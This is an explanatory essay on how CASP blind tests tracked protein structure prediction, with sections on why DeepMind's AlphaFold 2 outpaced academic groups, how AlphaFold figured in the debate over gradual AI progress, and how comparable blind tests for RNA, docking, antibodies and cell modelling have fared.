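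No single percentage of the gain can be credited to data, because the value of data depends on the method. Having 100 known relatives of a protein was nearly useless to PSICOV, gave DMPfold perhaps a one-in-three chance of finding the right fold, and is usually enough for AlphaFold 2. Using more sequences also takes new methods. Buchfink and colleagues estimate that searching an ungrouped database of up to 40 billion sequences can take 90 to 400 hours of processor time for a single protein, so most predictors could not use such a collection until someone found a fast way to group the sequences.

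## Why did a company overtake the academic groups?

DeepMind put one full-time team of machine-learning specialists and engineers on a problem that dozens of small laboratories were competing to solve. Those laboratories had published most of the ideas behind AlphaFold 1 and several behind AlphaFold 2. Their scores were rising too, but slowly enough that the accuracy reached in 2020 would probably have taken some years longer without DeepMind.

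### One team and dozens of laboratories

Mohammed AlQuraishi, who entered CASP13 with his own program, RGN, estimated in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018) that about ten researchers at DeepMind beat dozens of academic groups with a combined staff in the low hundreds. *Protein structure prediction using multiple deep neural networks* (Senior, Evans and colleagues) lists 19 authors for DeepMind's entry. One is DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, so not everyone on the list worked on the system full time. Another is David Jones, the academic whose program had led contact prediction in CASP11, so the company also had expert knowledge of proteins.

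Kryshtafovych and colleagues, who organise CASP, think the other CASP14 participants together had far more people and computing power than DeepMind. But these were spread across many rival groups, and the organisers partly blame research funding, especially in the United States, for encouraging such small-scale work.

Academic laboratories also had almost no professional software engineers. AlQuraishi thinks much of AlphaFold 1's success came from the team's ability to train large models, which is mostly an engineering task. He entered CASP without that support, using a version of RGN trained on data about two years old because he had no time to retrain it. CASP's automatic checks rejected all its raw predictions because some backbone angles were physically impossible. He had to run them through Rosetta, which made them acceptable but also changed them. He suspects that RGN did badly mainly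 because it made no use of co-evolution, so more engineers would not have been enough.

The CASP organisers say it is unclear whether DeepMind's computing was beyond the means of an ordinary academic group. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi wrote that training had used about 128 of Google's specialised processors for several weeks, a lot for a university but normal for this kind of problem. He was more surprised by Hassabis's statement that each prediction had used between 5 and 40 graphics processors for hours to days. Outeiral estimates that training AlphaFold 2 would cost $80,000 at 2026 prices, which a well-funded laboratory could afford, but this excludes the designs that the team tried and abandoned. AlQuraishi doubts that DeepMind would have found the simple ideas in AlphaFold 1 if it had not been able to test many alternatives quickly.

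Incentives differed as well. University groups train students and young researchers, who leave after a few years and need results under their own names to get their next job. DeepMind's researchers stayed, had few administrative duties and could all work on the same system. Its CASP14 abstract named 18 people as joint first authors, which AlQuraishi called a sign of an incentive structure "wholly foreign to academia". He also thought that different people at the same company would probably have got a different result.

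### Secrecy and the two-year cycle

The academic groups lost time by not sharing their work with each other. CASP was held every two years, and many groups kept their methods secret until the results were out. AlQuraishi contrasted this with machine learning, where researchers typically publish every few months, even if they are secretive in between.

In CASP13, Jinbo Xu's group predicted distances between residues, but kept only the most likely distance for each pair and used a fairly simple program to fold the chain. Yang Zhang's group predicted only contacts, but folded the chain with the much more sophisticated I-TASSER. AlQuraishi thinks the two groups together knew enough to build a system that might have rivalled AlphaFold 1. Because they worked separately, he expected no one to combine their ideas until CASP14.

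DeepMind's openness varied. In 2018 its researchers gave two talks with enough detail for other groups to start reproducing the method, and answered questions freely at a poster session. But they released no code, and the full description appeared many months later. In 2020 they gave a talk that, in AlQuraishi's words, "barely resembled a methods talk". The organisers agree that the talk fell short of what CASP expects, but add that CASP can't force anyone to release code. DeepMind published the full method and extensive code in 2021.

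The organisers doubt that the delay did much harm, because other groups had overtaken AlphaFold 1 within two years without its code. AlQuraishi worried more about goodwill, and about ideas that never become public. A company may try many approaches, but outsiders hear only about the one that won. He thought that if the work had taken ten years instead of four, several laboratories would have published ideas useful for other problems, though he would not have given up AlphaFold 2 for them.

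AlQuraishi's harshest comments were about drug companies. He found it absurd that firms with hundreds of thousands of employees had left a basic problem of biochemistry to an outsider. He called the 2018 result an indictment of both academic science and the pharmaceutical industry. The peer-reviewed version of his essay, AlQuraishi (2019), *AlphaFold at CASP13*, leaves out this commentary.

### What was borrowed and what was new

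AlphaFold 1 can fairly be described as completing a programme that academic groups had been building for a decade, and one reading of AlphaFold 2 is that it did the same. The CASP organisers say DeepMind built AlphaFold 1 "very clearly and directly" on methods from the CASP community. AlQuraishi credits about half of its improvement to a few simple ideas, such as using the whole range of predicted distances, and half to skilled engineering of the network. He also points out that academic groups made a gain of about the same size between CASP11 and CASP12, which got few headlines.

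Most parts of AlphaFold 2 also had forerunners:

| Part of the system | Earlier work | What DeepMind changed |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence from related sequences | Co-evolution methods of 2009–2012 | The network reads the sequences themselves, not just a summary of which positions vary together |
| A deep network for pairs of residues | Xu's group, 2016 | Attention and triangle updates replace convolutions |
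| Training on the error in the final structure | RGN and NEMO, two academic programs of 2018 | The network also uses full alignments |
| Networks that cope with rotation in space | Nathaniel Thomas, Tess Smidt and other machine-learning researchers | Invariant point attention, a version designed for protein chains |
| Templates | Modellers since before CASP1 | The network takes them as an additional input |

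The forerunners had not worked nearly as well. AlQuraishi designed RGN to predict a structure directly from sequence information, and John Ingraham and colleagues designed NEMO to do the same. Neither could compete with the leading methods, because both used less evolutionary information. AlQuraishi had also spent two years on networks that adjust atoms directly in three dimensions, but they needed so much computing power that they slowed him down. He found it "a bit painful to get scooped".

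DeepMind's contribution was therefore partly the components themselves and partly getting them to work together. Its ablation tests support this, because no single component accounted for the gain. A laboratory with only one or two of the ideas would have seen much less benefit and might have dropped them.

### How far AlphaFold 2 was ahead of the trend

The other reading is that AlphaFold 2 broke with everything before it. We can test this by extending the earlier trend to 2020 and comparing the predicted score with AlphaFold 2's actual score.

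AlQuraishi worked out the average gain per round on free-modelling targets between CASP10 and CASP12. The second-best method in CASP13 gained almost exactly that much over the previous round's best, while AlphaFold 1 gained about 1.8 times as much. The best group's average on these targets rose by 15 points in CASP13, from 41 to 56, so the usual gain was about 8 points. At that pace, a leading group that started from 41 in 2016 would have reached these scores:

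| Round | Expected average GDT_TS without DeepMind |
|---|---|
| CASP13 (2018) | 49 |
| CASP14 (2020) | 58 |
| CASP15 (2022) | 66 |
| CASP16 (2024) | 74 |
| CASP17 (2026) | 83 |

If this trend had continued, academic groups would have reached AlphaFold 2's level on such targets, a median score between 80 and 90, in about 2026. Even a trend line that includes AlphaFold 1's result, which rises by 15 points a round, gives a median of only 71 for 2020.

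These figures are rough because they depend on a straight line through a few averages, each from a different set of proteins. AlQuraishi told readers to take his version with "a mountainful of salt". But the organisers estimated that CASP14's targets were harder than those of the previous few rounds, so easy targets don't explain the gap.

AlQuraishi's own forecasts were also too pessimistic. In 2018 he expected a median backbone error of 4 ångströms by 2022, and in 2020 he thought the second-best group was roughly on course for that. AlphaFold 2's median error was already 1.6 ångströms, counting every residue. When he heard before the conference that DeepMind was going to declare the problem solved, he guessed that its median GDT_TS was about 80, which would have been four years of progress in two. The actual median was 92.4.

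AlphaFold 2's lead over other groups was just as unusual. The top academic groups, especially Baker's and Zhang's, had often finished close together. In CASP13, AlphaFold 1 had the best model for about a third of the targets, but Zhang's group had a slightly higher average GDT_TS over all 112 domains, 71.7 against 70.5. In CASP14, AlphaFold 2 was best on 88 of 97 targets by AlQuraishi's count. For some proteins, the second-best method scored around 20, about the same as a random structure, while AlphaFold 2 scored almost 90.

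AlphaFold 1 broke with the trend in scores, although most of its components had precursors. It advanced faster than usual in a direction others were already pursuing.

### When would it have happened without DeepMind?

The academic groups were also improving. In CASP14, the best models from groups other than DeepMind were substantially better than the best of CASP13. The best automatic servers, some of which anyone could use, roughly matched the best CASP13 results from any group, including DeepMind. AlQuraishi had predicted in 2018 that academic groups would improve quickly once they adopted AlphaFold 1's simple ideas.

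This suggests that AlphaFold 1 brought its result forward by at most about two years, and perhaps by less, because Xu's and Zhang's methods were already close. But the academic gains of 2020 were not independent of DeepMind. *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* describes trRosetta, a program that Baker's group and its collaborators published between the two rounds, as very similar to AlphaFold 1. Groups that had seen DeepMind's talks in 2018 knew which approach to copy, and might have progressed more slowly without the talks.

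RoseTTAFold, which Baker's group released in 2021, is the main evidence that a university laboratory could find the people and computing power to build a system like AlphaFold 2. Kryshtafovych and colleagues wrote that its developers had reported accuracy similar to AlphaFold 2's and had already opened a public server. The accuracy claim came from the developers, not from a blind CASP round.

Baker's group might not have thought of the design by itself. It had heard DeepMind outline the approach in 2020. DeepMind left out most of the details but disclosed that the network used attention instead of convolutions and produced coordinates directly. The CASP14 scores also showed everyone that near-experimental accuracy was possible, which AlQuraishi considered the most important thing the field had learned. Before 2020, a laboratory that spent two years on an idea like this could not know whether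 it would work.

DeepMind's presence also affected what academics chose to work on. After CASP13, AlQuraishi reported that nearly everyone he talked to was wondering whether it still made sense to stay in the field. If some of them left, the academic scores of 2020 were lower than they would have been without DeepMind. But the publicity probably drew in new researchers.

AlphaFold 2 seems to have come several years early. Extrapolating the trend gives about six years, and AlQuraishi's forecast of the late 2020s is similar. Both estimates assume that no academic group would have found a shortcut of its own. That is a strong assumption, because at least two groups were already working on end-to-end training, so an estimate of two or three years is hard to rule out.

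### AlphaFold 2 in the argument over gradual AI progress

In 2021 AlphaFold 2 came up in a series of published conversations in which the AI alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano debated whether AI will transform the world gradually or suddenly. Christiano expected gradual change, by which he meant that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He reasoned that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, which will already have large effects. He had asked people who disagreed for historical examples of the sudden jumps they had in mind.

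Yudkowsky's examples included nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers' aeroplane, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, and AlphaFold 2. He said AlphaFold 2 shocked specialists even after they had seen AlphaFold 1. He accepted that its parts probably had precedents, but thought only DeepMind knew how to combine so many of them without an example to copy.

He also accepted that AlphaFold 1 had come first, as Christiano's principle requires. He thought this made little difference, because AlphaFold 1 was not accurate enough to replace laboratory measurements and AlphaFold 2 was starting to be. He didn't claim that either system had changed the world much. He thought regulation and bureaucracy, not the speed of design, determined how long a new vaccine takes.

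The CASP record supports much of this. AlQuraishi was as surprised as Yudkowsky said specialists were, and the ablation tests show that many parts contributed. RoseTTAFold doesn't contradict the claim about DeepMind's unique skill, because Baker's group had an example to follow. The membrane receptor T1100 illustrates the point about thresholds. Other groups' models had the right fold, but only AlphaFold 2's were accurate enough to solve the crystal structure easily.

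Carl Shulman, another researcher who studies the future of AI, took Christiano's side in *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, using other examples. The research project AI Impacts had collected data on many technologies to look for large jumps, and Shulman said nuclear weapons were an extreme case. On measures of software, such as game ratings and standard benchmarks, he saw fairly steady progress, with no jumps on the scale of ten years of gains in a single year. He expected even fewer jumps on measures that matter to large industries.

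Shulman and Christiano both attributed AlphaGo's success to investment. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was exaggerating how big a jump AlphaGo was, and said rapid progress had been possible because people had previously invested so little in Go programs. Shulman pointed out that DeepMind had enormously increased spending on Go. He had used this analysis when he bet that AlphaGo would beat the champion Lee Sedol.

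The same explanation partly fits protein structure prediction. Drug companies had put almost nothing into it, and DeepMind brought a kind of engineering that the field lacked. But academics had worked on the problem for decades, with a few hundred people by 2018, so it was hardly neglected in the way Go was. The explanation fits better if the field is defined as large-scale deep learning for protein structures, which was not crowded. But if a defender of gradual progress can always find some narrower field that was uncrowded before a jump, the theory rules out very little.

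Shulman said he would count it as evidence for Yudkowsky's view if scores in automated programming or competition mathematics jumped because of one local discovery with a much larger effect than past advances such as the transformer, the attention-based design behind modern language models. AlphaFold 2 doesn't meet this test, because it concerned a different task, used attention itself, and owed its gain to many changes. It was still a very large jump by Shulman's other yardstick, since it achieved in two years what AlQuraishi had expected to take about ten.

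CASP also makes progress look more sudden than it is, because it measures only every two years. DeepMind's system may have improved in dozens of small steps between 2018 and 2020, but outsiders saw only the start and the end. Christiano could fairly call that gradual development, but the result surprised everyone outside the company, and in that respect the case supports Yudkowsky. It is much weaker evidence about economic effects, the main subject of Christiano's forecast.

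### The end of the AlphaFold team

In 2024 Hassabis and John Jumper, who co-led the work on AlphaFold 2, shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. In June 2026 Jumper announced that he was leaving for Anthropic, a rival AI company. The following month the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold team. According to Engadget's *Google shuts down its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold project*, a couple of Jumper's colleagues also went to Anthropic. DeepMind moved others to its sister company Isomorphic Labs or to projects connected with Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model. Pushmeet Kohli, a vice-president of research at DeepMind, said the company had spent nine years focusing on "grand challenges" with concrete goals, and that this strategy "has evolved".

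The break-up was less abrupt than the headlines suggested. A DeepMind spokesperson told Randolph (2026, *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*) that many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier. The public database of predicted structures and the prediction server are still available.

Moult told Randolph that the decision was "not surprising". He thought DeepMind had picked the problem because it offered a clean way to show the world and itself whether it had succeeded, and that, having succeeded, it needed a new mission. AlQuraishi had expected something similar in 2020, predicting that DeepMind would take on protein complexes next and then find fewer and fewer problems with a clear goal and plenty of data. He also thought its managers would see little reason to spend heavily on studying how proteins fold, because the company had already won the main prize.

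Outside scientists had another reason not to be alarmed. They no longer depended on the team, because other groups had reproduced and extended much of its work. In CASP16, two years before the news, the best entries for single proteins and for antibody complexes came from outside DeepMind, though both used AlphaFold.

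## What happened when other fields adopted the same kind of test?

Several neighbouring fields now run blind tests like CASP, but most have progressed more slowly. The clearest exception is protein docking, where scores jumped in 2022 after groups adopted AlphaFold 2. RNA is the closest comparison, because its tests check predictions against the same kind of answer as CASP's and score them in a similar way. Researchers have run these tests since about 2010, but accuracy still depends mainly on whether a laboratory has already measured a similar structure.

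### From docking to drug discovery

| Test | Since | Task | Hidden answer | Main score | Recorded progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPRI | 2001 | Predict how proteins fit together | Unpublished structures of complexes | Quality class, from incorrect to high | High-quality models for 8% of targets in 2020, about 40% in 2022 |
| CAFA | 2010 | Predict what proteins do | Functions that biologists report after the deadline | Best balance of precision and recall, from 0 to 1 | By the third round, slight gains on two of three kinds of function |
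| CAGI | 2010 | Predict the effects of gene variants | Unpublished laboratory and clinical data | Varies, often a correlation | Over 50 challenges, rising accuracy for variants that alter a protein, less clear results elsewhere |
| SAMPL | 2008 | Predict simple physical quantities that matter for drug binding | New measurements | Average error | Errors of about 0.5 log units for the best methods on one property in 2019, but no single trend |
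| D3R | 2015–2019 | Predict where and how tightly drug candidates bind | Drug companies' unpublished data | Distance error and rank correlation | Accurate positions for some proteins, no steady gain in ranking by strength |
| CACHE | 2022 | Find new molecules that bind a chosen protein | None until a laboratory tests the proposals | Number of confirmed binders | 7 confirmed hits in the first challenge, which began with 1,955 molecules |

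CAPRI's assessors compare each model with the measured complex, checking how many of the true contacts it reproduces and how far the partners are from their correct positions. CAPRI's *Round 65*, its seventh joint round with CASP, had 54 targets in 2026. Groups could submit up to 100 models for each target and had to rank their best five. Other participants, called scorers, then received the models in random order without names and tried to pick out the good ones. This tests selection separately from modelling, which is useful because selection was long a weak point in protein modelling.

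CAPRI's scores jumped after it had been running for about two decades. Its assessors, like those of CASP15, credited AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold-Multimer for the improvement, so it came largely from work on single proteins.

CAFA's organisers can begin a test before anyone knows the answers. They release a very large set of proteins whose functions are unknown or only partly known, collect predictions, and wait several months while biologists publish new findings. The proteins with new findings become the test set, which in the first round contained 866 of the original 48,298. This gives the organisers a steady supply of answers with little effort, but the answers are incomplete. If a program predicts that a protein binds DNA and nobody has checked, CAFA counts the prediction as wrong, even though an experiment might later confirm it.

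CAGI, which Moult helped to found, and SAMPL change their tasks from round to round, which makes it hard to draw a trend line like CASP's. Participants may predict how a mutation affects an enzyme in one CAGI challenge and which patients have a disease in another. D3R kept its task fairly constant but used only a few proteins in each round, and methods that ranked compounds well for one protein often did poorly on the next. It also depended on drug companies for data. It stopped after four main rounds, and CASP began testing ligand predictions in 2022.

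CACHE is the most practical of the six. In its first challenge, 23 teams each chose up to 100 purchasable molecules they expected to bind to part of LRRK2, a protein linked to Parkinson's disease. No molecule was known to bind there. In the first laboratory test, 73 of the 1,955 molecules (about 4 per cent) appeared to bind. The teams then proposed similar molecules, and the laboratory used a second kind of measurement. Seven distinct hits remained, all weak. The organisers concluded that recent advances were not enough for a difficult target like this one.

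### RNA

RNA is a chain of four common kinds of nucleotides. Some RNA carries genetic messages, but many RNA molecules fold into shapes that speed up reactions or detect other molecules. Nucleotides pair up by well-known rules to form short double helices. This pattern of pairs is RNA's secondary structure. The full shape also depends on less regular contacts that hold the helices in place, and these are harder to predict.

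Attempts to model RNA began in the 1960s, according to *When will RNA get its AlphaFold moment?* The first continuing blind test, RNA-Puzzles, began in about 2010. Laboratories supply structures before publication, according to *RNA-Puzzles in the AI era* (Miao and Westhof, 2026). Servers then have 48 hours to respond, human experts have three to four weeks, and each method may submit up to five models. RNA-Puzzles differs from CASP mainly in being smaller. *RNA-Puzzles Round V* (2024) covers predictions by 18 groups for 23 structures, while CASP14 alone had 96 evaluation units.

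Programs that predict RNA structure also have far less data to learn from. RNA-only structures make up about 1 per cent of the PDB today, which is roughly as many structures as the whole PDB held when CASP began.

CASP added RNA in 2022. In *Assessment of nucleic acid structure prediction in CASP16*, Kretsch, Hummer and colleagues (2025) examined predictions that 65 groups submitted for 42 targets containing RNA or DNA. For single chains, they reported the TM-score, with the distance d₀ adapted to RNA. A score above 0.45 usually means the fold is right. At least one group reached that level on 21 of 36 targets, and 19 of those 21 had a template.

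The assessors also estimated how high a good prediction should score. They compared pairs of structures of the same RNA that different laboratories had measured independently. When the measurements were reasonably sharp, the pairs matched with a score between 0.8 and 1.0, so 0.8 is a fair goal. Only three predictions passed 0.8, excluding targets with a template that was already that close. All three were of well-studied kinds of RNA with a reasonable template and thousands of known relatives.

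To measure progress, Kretsch and colleagues subtracted the best template's score from the best model's score for each target. The average margin was 0.027 in earlier rounds and 0.060 in CASP16, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.13). They left out four human-designed RNAs from CASP15 because human experts had been able to guess the designers' intentions. For automatic servers, the margin rose from −0.067 to 0.022, which is very unlikely to be chance. The servers' models used to be worse than the best available template and are now slightly better. Protein servers had caught up in a similar way in the 2000s.

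Deep learning did not yet dominate. The highest-ranked group, Vfold, was a team of human experts who combined templates with a physical simulation. Twelve groups beat AlphaFold 3 on single chains, partly because AlphaFold 3 does not search for RNA templates.

Alignments helped, though less than they do for proteins. Several groups predicted the overall fold of OLE, a natural bacterial RNA with no template, probably because it had many known relatives and a good deal of published research. Results for ROOL, a family of large RNAs with no known structure at the time, also suggest that alignments helped. The standard search found an effective number of 281 related sequences for one member, whose best model scored 0.376, and 16 for another, whose best model scored 0.284. The model was better for the RNA with more relatives, though both models were failures.

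Groups did best on secondary structure, which they predicted accurately even without templates. But in *Functional Relevance of CASP16 Nucleic Acid Predictions as Evaluated by Structure Providers*, 12 of the laboratories that supplied the targets report that models were often inaccurate in the regions that matter most for function, such as the places where an RNA enzyme carries out its reaction. These regions often depend on bends and unusual contacts that affect few nucleotides and so have little effect on an overall score.

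In 2017, *RNA-Puzzles Round III* found that templates could give very accurate models of RNA structures, but that success without templates depended on the RNA's size and complexity. *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction* describes RNA structure prediction as still in a "pre-AlphaFold era".

### The Kaggle contest

In February 2025 a group including CASP's Moult and Kryshtafovych offered the RNA problem to outsiders on Kaggle, a website that runs machine-learning competitions. More than 1,700 teams took part. *Template-based RNA structure prediction advanced through a blind code competition* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2025) describes the design and results.

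Teams submitted programs instead of predictions. Kaggle ran each program on hidden sequences, without internet access, so no participant saw the sequences and no human expert could intervene. Each program had to return five models per RNA. To make entry easier, the organisers asked for the position of only one atom in each nucleotide.

For the first three months, a public leaderboard showed each program's average score on a set of hidden targets. At first these were 20 RNAs from CASP16 whose structures were still unpublished. After seven weeks the organisers removed those that were about to become public and added others, for a total of eight. For the final test, in September 2025, they ran two programs from each team, as submitted by the May deadline, on 20 RNAs whose sequences and structures had been released only after that deadline. Ten of these had also been RNA-Puzzles targets, so the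 programs could be compared with Vfold's blind predictions.

| Entrant | Public leaderboard, 8 targets | Final test, 10 RNA-Puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| john | 0.671 | 0.491 |
| odat | 0.653 | 0.418 |
| Eigen | 0.615 | 0.425 |
| Vfold (human experts) | 0.461 | 0.507 |

On the public leaderboard, the best program led Vfold by 0.21. On the final test it was slightly behind, but the difference was not statistically significant. Lee and colleagues give two reasons why the leaderboard comparison favored the programs. Teams could submit two versions a day and see the average score each time, which gave them indirect information about the hidden answers. They also worked up to a year after Vfold made its CASP16 predictions, so they had newer structures to use as templates. The two sets of targets also differ, so the loss of feedback does not explain all of the drop in the programs' scores.

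The two best programs relied on finding templates, a method that most recent RNA programs had abandoned for deep learning. The winner's program also used a deep network for some targets, but its average score on all 20 final targets rose from 0.577 to 0.593 when the organisers later switched the network off. Eigen, in third place, used a retrained open version of AlphaFold 3 without templates. All three did significantly better than AlphaFold 3 itself, and on most measures the differences among them were not statistically significant.

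This was an unusually good year for templates. Of the 20 final targets, 19 had a structure in the PDB with the right overall fold, compared with 19 of 34 in CASP16 and 3 of 12 in CASP15. Templates made a large difference for the ROOL family of RNAs, which no group could model in CASP16. By the time of the final test, laboratories had published structures of some family members, and the two template programs scored 0.703 and 0.746 on another member, while Eigen's network scored 0.204.

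Lee and colleagues later combined templates, alignments and deep learning in a program called RNAPro, which averaged 0.640 on the final targets. By then they knew which approaches had worked on those targets, and they say the program needs a new blind test. On one target, every program they tried scored lower than the best template in the PDB.

In their call for CASP17 targets, the CASP organisers conclude from the two tests that deep-learning methods for RNA and DNA are usually no better than classical ones, and that both "fail badly" when no related structure is known. The Kaggle result is slightly more favourable to deep learning, since Eigen finished level with the template programs within the margin of error. But the Kaggle test included only one RNA target without a template, so it provides little evidence about such cases.

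### RNA in 2026

RNA was a large part of CASP17, which had released 35 RNA targets partway through the season. Mao and Yang report that the team from Nankai University and Tianjin ranked first among servers for complexes of proteins with RNA or DNA, but they again give no accuracy scores.

Developers of new programs keep reporting gains. *New AI Tool Rivals AlphaFold 3 in Mapping RNA*, press material republished by Technology Networks, describes RNAbpFlow, which builds a structure from the sequence and a list of base pairs, without an alignment. RNAbpFlow found the right fold for 12 of 14 RNAs, against 8 for AlphaFold 3. The article calls this a blind test, but the test used an established benchmark, and 14 RNAs is a small sample. Programs that use alignments still did better on larger RNAs. RNAbpFlow's developers planned to enter an improved version in CASP17.

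Another approach is to make up for the shortage of data. Xinhua reports that a team at the University of Science and Technology of China trained its structRFM model on about 21 million RNA sequences labelled with secondary structures. A computer had predicted the labels, so they can't contain much information that existing programs couldn't already produce. AlphaFold 2 improved by training on its own predictions, but the network that made them was already accurate.

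### Antibody contests

Antibodies have become a popular subject for blind tests because many drugs are antibodies and CASP showed that programs handle them badly. The hidden answer in these contests is usually a laboratory measurement instead of a structure.

*AIntibody* (2024), by Erasmus, Spector and colleagues, announced a contest in which laboratories would test the participants' designs. The results appeared in *Nature Biotechnology* in August 2026. According to Aureka (2026), a company that won one of the three tasks, 29 organisations took part and the organisers tested 511 antibodies. All the antibodies targeted the part of the coronavirus spike protein that attaches to human cells.

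In the task that Aureka won, participants received data from the first stage of a laboratory's effort to improve an antibody. The laboratory had changed five of the antibody's binding loops separately and recorded which changes helped. Participants had two weeks to propose up to ten antibodies that combined or extended such changes. The laboratory had also carried out the second stage itself but kept the results secret. The organisers could therefore compare predictions directly with the experimental work that prediction might replace, which CASP doesn't do.

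By Aureka's account, its best design bound with a dissociation constant of 94.7 picomolar (lower means tighter), about 2,000 times better than the original antibody. The laboratory's own best antibody reached 113 picomolar, which works out to about 1,700 times better. Aureka's design therefore bound only slightly more tightly, but it took under a week, compared with the laboratory's three months. Aureka also says that no other team matched its result. The company has an obvious interest in that result, and the spike protein is one of the most studied proteins in the world. The contest has had only one round, so it can't yet show whether methods are improving.

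Ginkgo Datapoints, a company that produces biological data, held a different contest from September to November 2025. Teams used programs to predict five properties that determine whether an antibody is practical as a drug, such as how well it withstands heat and how much of it cells produce. Van Niekerk, Moller and colleagues (2026) report in *Ginkgo Datapoints Antibody Developability Competition outcomes* that 113 teams entered. The teams could train their programs on public data for 246 antibodies, and the organisers tested the programs on 80 others.

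| Property | Best rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Hydrophobicity (how strongly it avoids water) | 0.708 |
| Stability under heat | 0.392 |
| Tendency to bind the wrong things | 0.356 |
| Tendency to stick to itself | 0.337 |
| Amount produced by cells | 0.310 |

Only the first of these results is impressive. With 80 antibodies, random guesses would produce correlations scattered around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.11. If 113 teams guessed at random and independently, the best would reach about 0.29 on average. Many entries were probably similar, which lowers that figure, but the best result for production is still not much better than luck could explain.

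Programs consistently did worse on the hidden antibodies than they had on the public ones, so they had partly learned peculiarities of the training set. Van Niekerk and colleagues conclude that the available data are too few and too inconsistent, and call for larger collections measured in a standard way.

### The Virtual Cell Challenge

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, launched its Virtual Cell Challenge in June 2025. Its scientists had reduced the activity of about 300 genes in human stem cells, one gene at a time, and measured how the activity of the other genes changed in about 300,000 cells. Teams saw the results for half of those genes and had to predict the effects of reducing the activity of others. More than a thousand teams submitted predictions.

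The problem was the score, which averaged three measures. The first measured the overall size of the errors, and the second checked whether the program had identified which genes changed significantly. The third checked whether the prediction for one gene was closer to that gene's true result than to the results for other genes. Each was scaled so that a simple baseline, the average effect of all the training genes, scored 0 and a perfect prediction scored 1. Anything worse than the baseline also scored 0.

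Participants and outside critics noticed that the scoring could be exploited. Exaggerating the predicted changes could improve the second and third measures while making the errors much larger. Suppose a model scores 0.1 on error size and 0.2 on each of the other two measures, for an average of 0.17. If exaggerating its predictions raises those two scores to 0.3 and 0.4, the average rises to 0.23 even if the errors become far worse than the baseline's, because the error score can't fall below 0. A biologist who wanted to know how a cell would respond would prefer the unexaggerated predictions. The institute responded by adding a prize for results across a wider range of measures.

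The hidden data in this contest were sound, and keeping them secret did nothing to prevent the problem. CASP's GDT_TS score can also be improved in ways that don't help users, but large gains are hard to get without putting more of the protein in the right place.

### Which features go with progress?

A clear answer, a supply of new targets, plenty of training data and a score that reflects what users need all seem to help. No test outside protein structure has had all four for long. There are too few tests to separate the effects statistically, and fields with good data also tend to attract more money and people.

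RNA structure prediction shows that clear answers and blind tests do not guarantee progress. By contrast, CAFA has an excellent supply of targets but incomplete answers, and its gains have been small. The Ginkgo contest had clear enough measurements but was limited mainly by the amount of data. D3R and CACHE depend on expensive data for a few proteins at a time, so even a large improvement in methods would take years to distinguish from differences between the proteins.

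The most common explanation for the lack of an RNA AlphaFold is the shortage of RNA structures. That is probably part of the reason, but the number of structures can't be all of it. When Ahdritz and colleagues trained OpenFold, a copy of AlphaFold 2, on 1,000 varied protein chains, it still learned a good deal, and the PDB holds more RNA structures than that. However, many of those RNA structures are near-copies of each other. RNA alignments are also harder to build. RNA has only four kinds of nucleotide, so two unrelated sequences match at about a quarter of their positions by chance, compared with about a twentieth for proteins. Kretsch and colleagues checked 35 RNA targets in CASP16 and found that 16 had few known relatives. It is also possible that nobody has yet found the right design for RNA, as was true of proteins for most of CASP's history.

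CAPRI makes it harder to list the features that make a test like this work. Its targets, answers and scores were much the same in 2022 as in 2020, yet the share of targets with high-quality models rose fivefold. Someone looking at docking in 2018 would have seen a well-run test with a poor record, and might have concluded that the problem didn't suit this approach.

Miao and Westhof think the RNA tests need to change. They want organisers to check whether a program has already seen a close relative of the target in training, and to report such cases separately from predictions of new shapes. They would also separate human experts, automatic servers and mixed teams, and give separate results for the overall fold and for the contacts that function depends on. Because 19 of the 20 targets in the Kaggle final had a template, a biologist can learn very little from a single average about what to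 expect for an RNA without one.

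## What did the blind test and the clear target contribute?

CASP's best-supported contribution was to separate real advances from apparent ones, which is why structural biologists could accept AlphaFold 2's results before they knew how the system worked. The evidence that the test caused the advances is weaker. Protein modellers had the same test and much the same scoring measure throughout the plateau, and RNA modellers have had blind tests since about 2010 without a comparable breakthrough.

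CASP was founded on a broader assumption. According to an abstract that the GoldLab Foundation published for a talk by the Protein Structure Prediction Center's director, progress in any field depends on accurately assessing current methods, and modelling methods can only be assessed if the modeller doesn't know the answer. Wodak, Vajda and colleagues (2023) also say that blind experiments played an important role in building up the field. Wodak is not neutral, since she led one of the three assessment teams in CASP's first round and later assessed CAPRI.

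### Checking claims

Before 1994, a modeller could report success on a structure that was already known. CASP tested such claims, and they often failed. It added contact prediction as a category in 1996. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report no significant improvement in this category between 2000 and 2014, even though sequence databases grew enormously, which should have helped. Several groups published new statistical methods during those years, and without a blind test, people could easily have believed that each one had already advanced the field.

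In their 2026 call for targets, CASP's organisers likewise used the CASP16 and Kaggle results to rebut claims that deep learning had solved the structures of RNA and DNA.

A blind test can also make a surprising success believable. In 2020 one assessor wondered whether group 427, which was AlphaFold 2, had cheated. Target T1100, which no laboratory had been able to solve, helped rule that out. The organisers accepted that AlphaFold 2 had solved the single-protein problem months before DeepMind published the method. If DeepMind had reported the same accuracy from its own tests, outsiders would have had to trust the claim until the code came out in 2021. In these cases CASP's results directly changed what people had reason to believe, which is evidence that CASP had a causal effect and did not just come first.

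People can still repeat a claim that CASP has refuted. On its website, the US National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), CASP's main funder, quotes Krzysztof Fidelis, one of the organisers, crediting CASP with "bringing rigor into the field". On the same page, NIGMS states that average accuracy "has increased with every CASP competition", but the organisers reported "no detectable progress" after the 2008 round.

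### Finding good ideas and spreading them

CASP ranks whole systems, so it often can't show which part of a winning system made it better. DeepMind switched from fragment assembly to gradient descent partway through CASP13, and learned how much the switch helped only by comparing the two methods later. CASP is better at identifying a broad approach that works for many groups. Every leading group in the 2018 contact category used deep networks, so one group's skill was no longer a plausible explanation for the strong results.

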